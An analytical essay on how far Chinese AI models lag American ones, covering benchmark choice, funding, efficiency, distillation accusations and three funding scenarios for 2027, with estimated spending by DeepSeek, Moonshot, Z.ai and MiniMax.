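Public tests probably make Chinese models look better than they are. Labs can train on questions like those in a well-known test, and a high score helps a small lab attract customers and investors. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on eight private tests, whose questions aren't published, and four to six months behind on nine public ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put Moonshot's previous model at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on tests.

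The choice of tests can also change the gap a lot in a few weeks. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By late November it scored 47, and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi's score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, adding one that penalizes made-up answers. The gap also grew because Anthropic had released a stronger model.

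None of these studies can include models that American labs have built but not released. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. In *GLM-5.3*, he calls this probably the biggest reason Chinese labs appear to stay at the frontier. If an American lab holds a model back for two months and a Chinese lab for one week, a public lag of three months is a lag of nearly five months in what the labs can build.

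### Has the lag followed the money?

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed and widened without following the funding ratio. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, read approximate values from Epoch AI's index for *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to 9 by November 2025. It was 5 points when SCSP later compared Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3.

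American venture investment rose from 2.5 times China's in 2023 to 3.7 times in 2024, so Chinese models did most of their catching up while their relative funding was getting worse. The ratio rose again in 2025, and the gap between Chinese and American models also widened, but one such year is weak evidence that funding was the cause.

The swings fit a pattern in which an American lab makes an advance and others then work out how to repeat it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined score out of 100 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

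### How do labs with less money stay close?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A rough calculation shows how far behind that should leave a lab. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. A lab with a tenth of the computing power and equally good methods can match the leader's result once methods have improved tenfold:

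6ᵗ = 10, so t ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months

The measured lag is well under a year, so something is helping Chinese labs more than American ones. General progress in methods can't explain the difference, because it helps both.

Having less money may help labs by making them more efficient. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any piece of text, which saves a great deal of computing power. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, sees such designs as a response to scarce capital and price-sensitive customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's comparable model, o1, took ten times as many.

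Epoch AI doubts that efficiency alone can close a tenfold gap, though. Testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, so richer labs can test more of them. They can also copy the methods that Chinese labs publish. American developers have also begun building products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

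Published research lets a lab that is behind skip some experiments. Several labs released reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's o1. Copying still takes time, because a lab has to work out the details and then do a training run that may last three months.

Chinese labs also pay their researchers less. Epoch AI puts junior pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or about $104,000 to $209,000 annually. Staff made up less than a quarter of operating expenses at both Z.ai and MiniMax before they listed, so even doubling everyone's pay would have raised total costs by less than a quarter. Low pay also makes it harder to keep the best researchers from moving to American labs.

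Finally, a small lab can do fewer things. Lambert notes that Z.ai's main GLM models handle only text, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve many kinds of customers. Z.ai could focus on coding, where GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models with about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3.

### How much comes from distillation?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American labs now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and similar techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Much of that computing power goes to attempts that fail. A lab that collects the successful answers can train its own model on them without repeating the failed attempts. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after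 it trained on 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's strongest model.

American labs accuse their Chinese rivals of distilling their models (training on the models' output) on a large scale, often through fake accounts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Later that month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distillation. In October, The Information's sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

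There is little public evidence that Moonshot developed its models through distillation. The company has denied doing so, and nobody has published account records or training data that would settle the matter, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. When American officials accused Moonshot of copying in July, researchers objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to original engineering in Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

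Estimates of how much distillation matters vary with what they include. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States at all. The difference covers every benefit of following, including published research, proven methods and stolen secrets, so distillation's share must be smaller. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but by less than tenfold.

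Lambert thinks distillation isn't the major factor. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. A lab can't copy the equipment and practice environments for that from a chatbot's answers, but it may be able to buy the environments, since American data companies have reportedly been selling them to Chinese labs. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but explains nowhere near all of its quality. Moonshot also built a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

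The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Khan compares distillation with the lag, which might otherwise be a year, so six months is a large part of it, while Lambert compares it with everything Chinese labs have learned to do since 2022, of which six months is a small part.

ByteDance offers a partial test of this. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distill other companies' models, because a lab that copies can keep closing the gap with the leaders but will struggle to overtake them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that the instruction was also reportedly meant to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of it. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has other income.

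Chinese models trained after both Anthropic and OpenAI tighten their defenses against distillation will provide a better test. If distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, those models should fall further behind. Anthropic said in October that new defenses had cut the data that distillers collected by 90–99%, though it expects them to adapt. Some labs reportedly switched to OpenAI's models, which were easier to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to show whether the gap will widen.

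### Will the lag grow?

Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could reach nine months, up from three to six, as American labs block distillation and Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Its founder, Tang Jie, had already said in January that the gap "may be widening", as Liu reported in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

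The gap may also widen in the longer term, because more of the work of improving a model now consists of repeated experiments and reinforcement learning, and labs have to pay for much of that themselves. Anthropic's research computing budget is more than 20 times as large as Z.ai's or MiniMax's.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. A lab with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research, and the labs with the most chips also have the best models. Epoch AI thought in April that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in models could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

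According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, because only companies that earn money from AI can keep investing in it. OpenAI and Anthropic bring in about ten times as much revenue as the leading Chinese developers combined.

The main reply is that following costs less than leading. Each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the one before, so even a large advantage in chips gives a fairly small lead in time. Mozilla also found that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. But the lag can't keep shrinking at that rate for long once the follower has nothing left to copy, and Mozilla's data stop on September 1, before the latest American releases.

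Chinese labs' new money is also too recent to show in their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised little in 2025 and got most of their 2026 money between June and October. After raising money, a lab has to find chips, run experiments and train for months. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 therefore mostly reflect earlier, smaller budgets, and the first models to benefit fully from the 2026 fundraising should appear in 2027.

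The same delay applies to American money, though. The proceeds of Anthropic's November listing haven't paid for a model yet. The Chinese labs' new funding is a good reason to expect better models from them in 2027, but a weaker reason to expect a smaller gap with American models.

### Three cases for 2027

How much the independent Chinese labs can spend next year depends largely on whether they can raise more money. The estimates below cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. They matter less for ByteDance and Alibaba, which can draw on other businesses and bank loans.

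The four labs will probably have about $33 billion in cash at the end of 2026. DeepSeek raised $23.4 billion and probably spent no more than $3.0 billion this year, which leaves about $20.4 billion. Z.ai will have about $5.1 billion if it keeps spending $0.7 billion a month, and MiniMax will have about $2.6 billion. Moonshot doesn't publish accounts, so its $5 billion is a guess based on the $5.5 billion it raised in May and July. These estimates exclude gross profit from customers, which is probably only $1–2 billion.

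**Listings succeed.** As planned, Moonshot raises $5 billion in Hong Kong and Z.ai raises $2.2 billion in Shanghai. DeepSeek raises $7.8 billion by selling 8% of itself at its October valuation. Z.ai and Anthropic sold about the same share in their listings. Z.ai and MiniMax replace the convertible bonds that fall due in 2027 with new ones. All four companies expect to raise money again, so they plan for their cash to last 18 months and spend two-thirds of it in 2027.

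In this scenario, the market stays shut and no lab raises new money. Z.ai and MiniMax repay their $3.8 billion in bonds, and each lab spreads its remaining cash over two years.

**The state steps in.** The market stays shut, but state-linked investors put $4.2 billion into the labs, the same amount they put into DeepSeek's autumn round, and the labs spend it over two years. The government also builds the 2 trillion yuan ($300 billion) network of data centers it was considering, but at half the planned speed, because government guidance funds have paid out only about half of their commitments, according to a CSET finding that Zhao cites. Together, the four labs receive a tenth of the new computing power, a share worth $3.0 billion a year. They split the investment and the computing power equally.

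| Estimated spending, $ billions | 2026 | 2027, listings succeed | 2027, market shut | 2027, state steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Moonshot | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Z.ai | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| MiniMax | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| **Total, rounded** | **10** | **32** | **15** | **20** |
| Computing power, 2026 = 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Change in lag during 2027 | | +2 months | +6 months | +5 months |

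The row for computing power assumes that half of any extra spending goes to higher chip prices. Assuming labs keep using the same share of their computing power for final training runs, those runs could roughly double in size if the listings succeed, grow by half with state help, and grow by a fifth if the market stays shut. If chip supply didn't grow, the three cases would look much the same.

The last row assumes that American labs triple their computing power in 2027, which is roughly what Anthropic's payments due over the next year imply, and that methods still improve sixfold a year. If the listings succeed, the American advantage grows by a further factor of 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.4, which better methods would take a little over two months to make up.

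This method probably overstates how fast the lag will grow. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, while the general lag stayed at about three to four months. The differences between the cases are more reliable than the estimates for each case. A good year for listings adds about four months of progress compared with a shut market, and state help on this scale adds one or two.

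The totals also hide large differences between the labs. Even in a shut market, DeepSeek could spend more than three times as much as in 2026, if it could get the chips. Z.ai would have to cut its spending by about three-quarters, and the state's help would make up less than half of the cut.

None of the funding cases includes tighter limits on distillation. If Khan is right that the lag would almost double without distillation, effective defenses at the American labs could put Chinese labs another three to six months behind, about as much as the difference between the best and worst cases.
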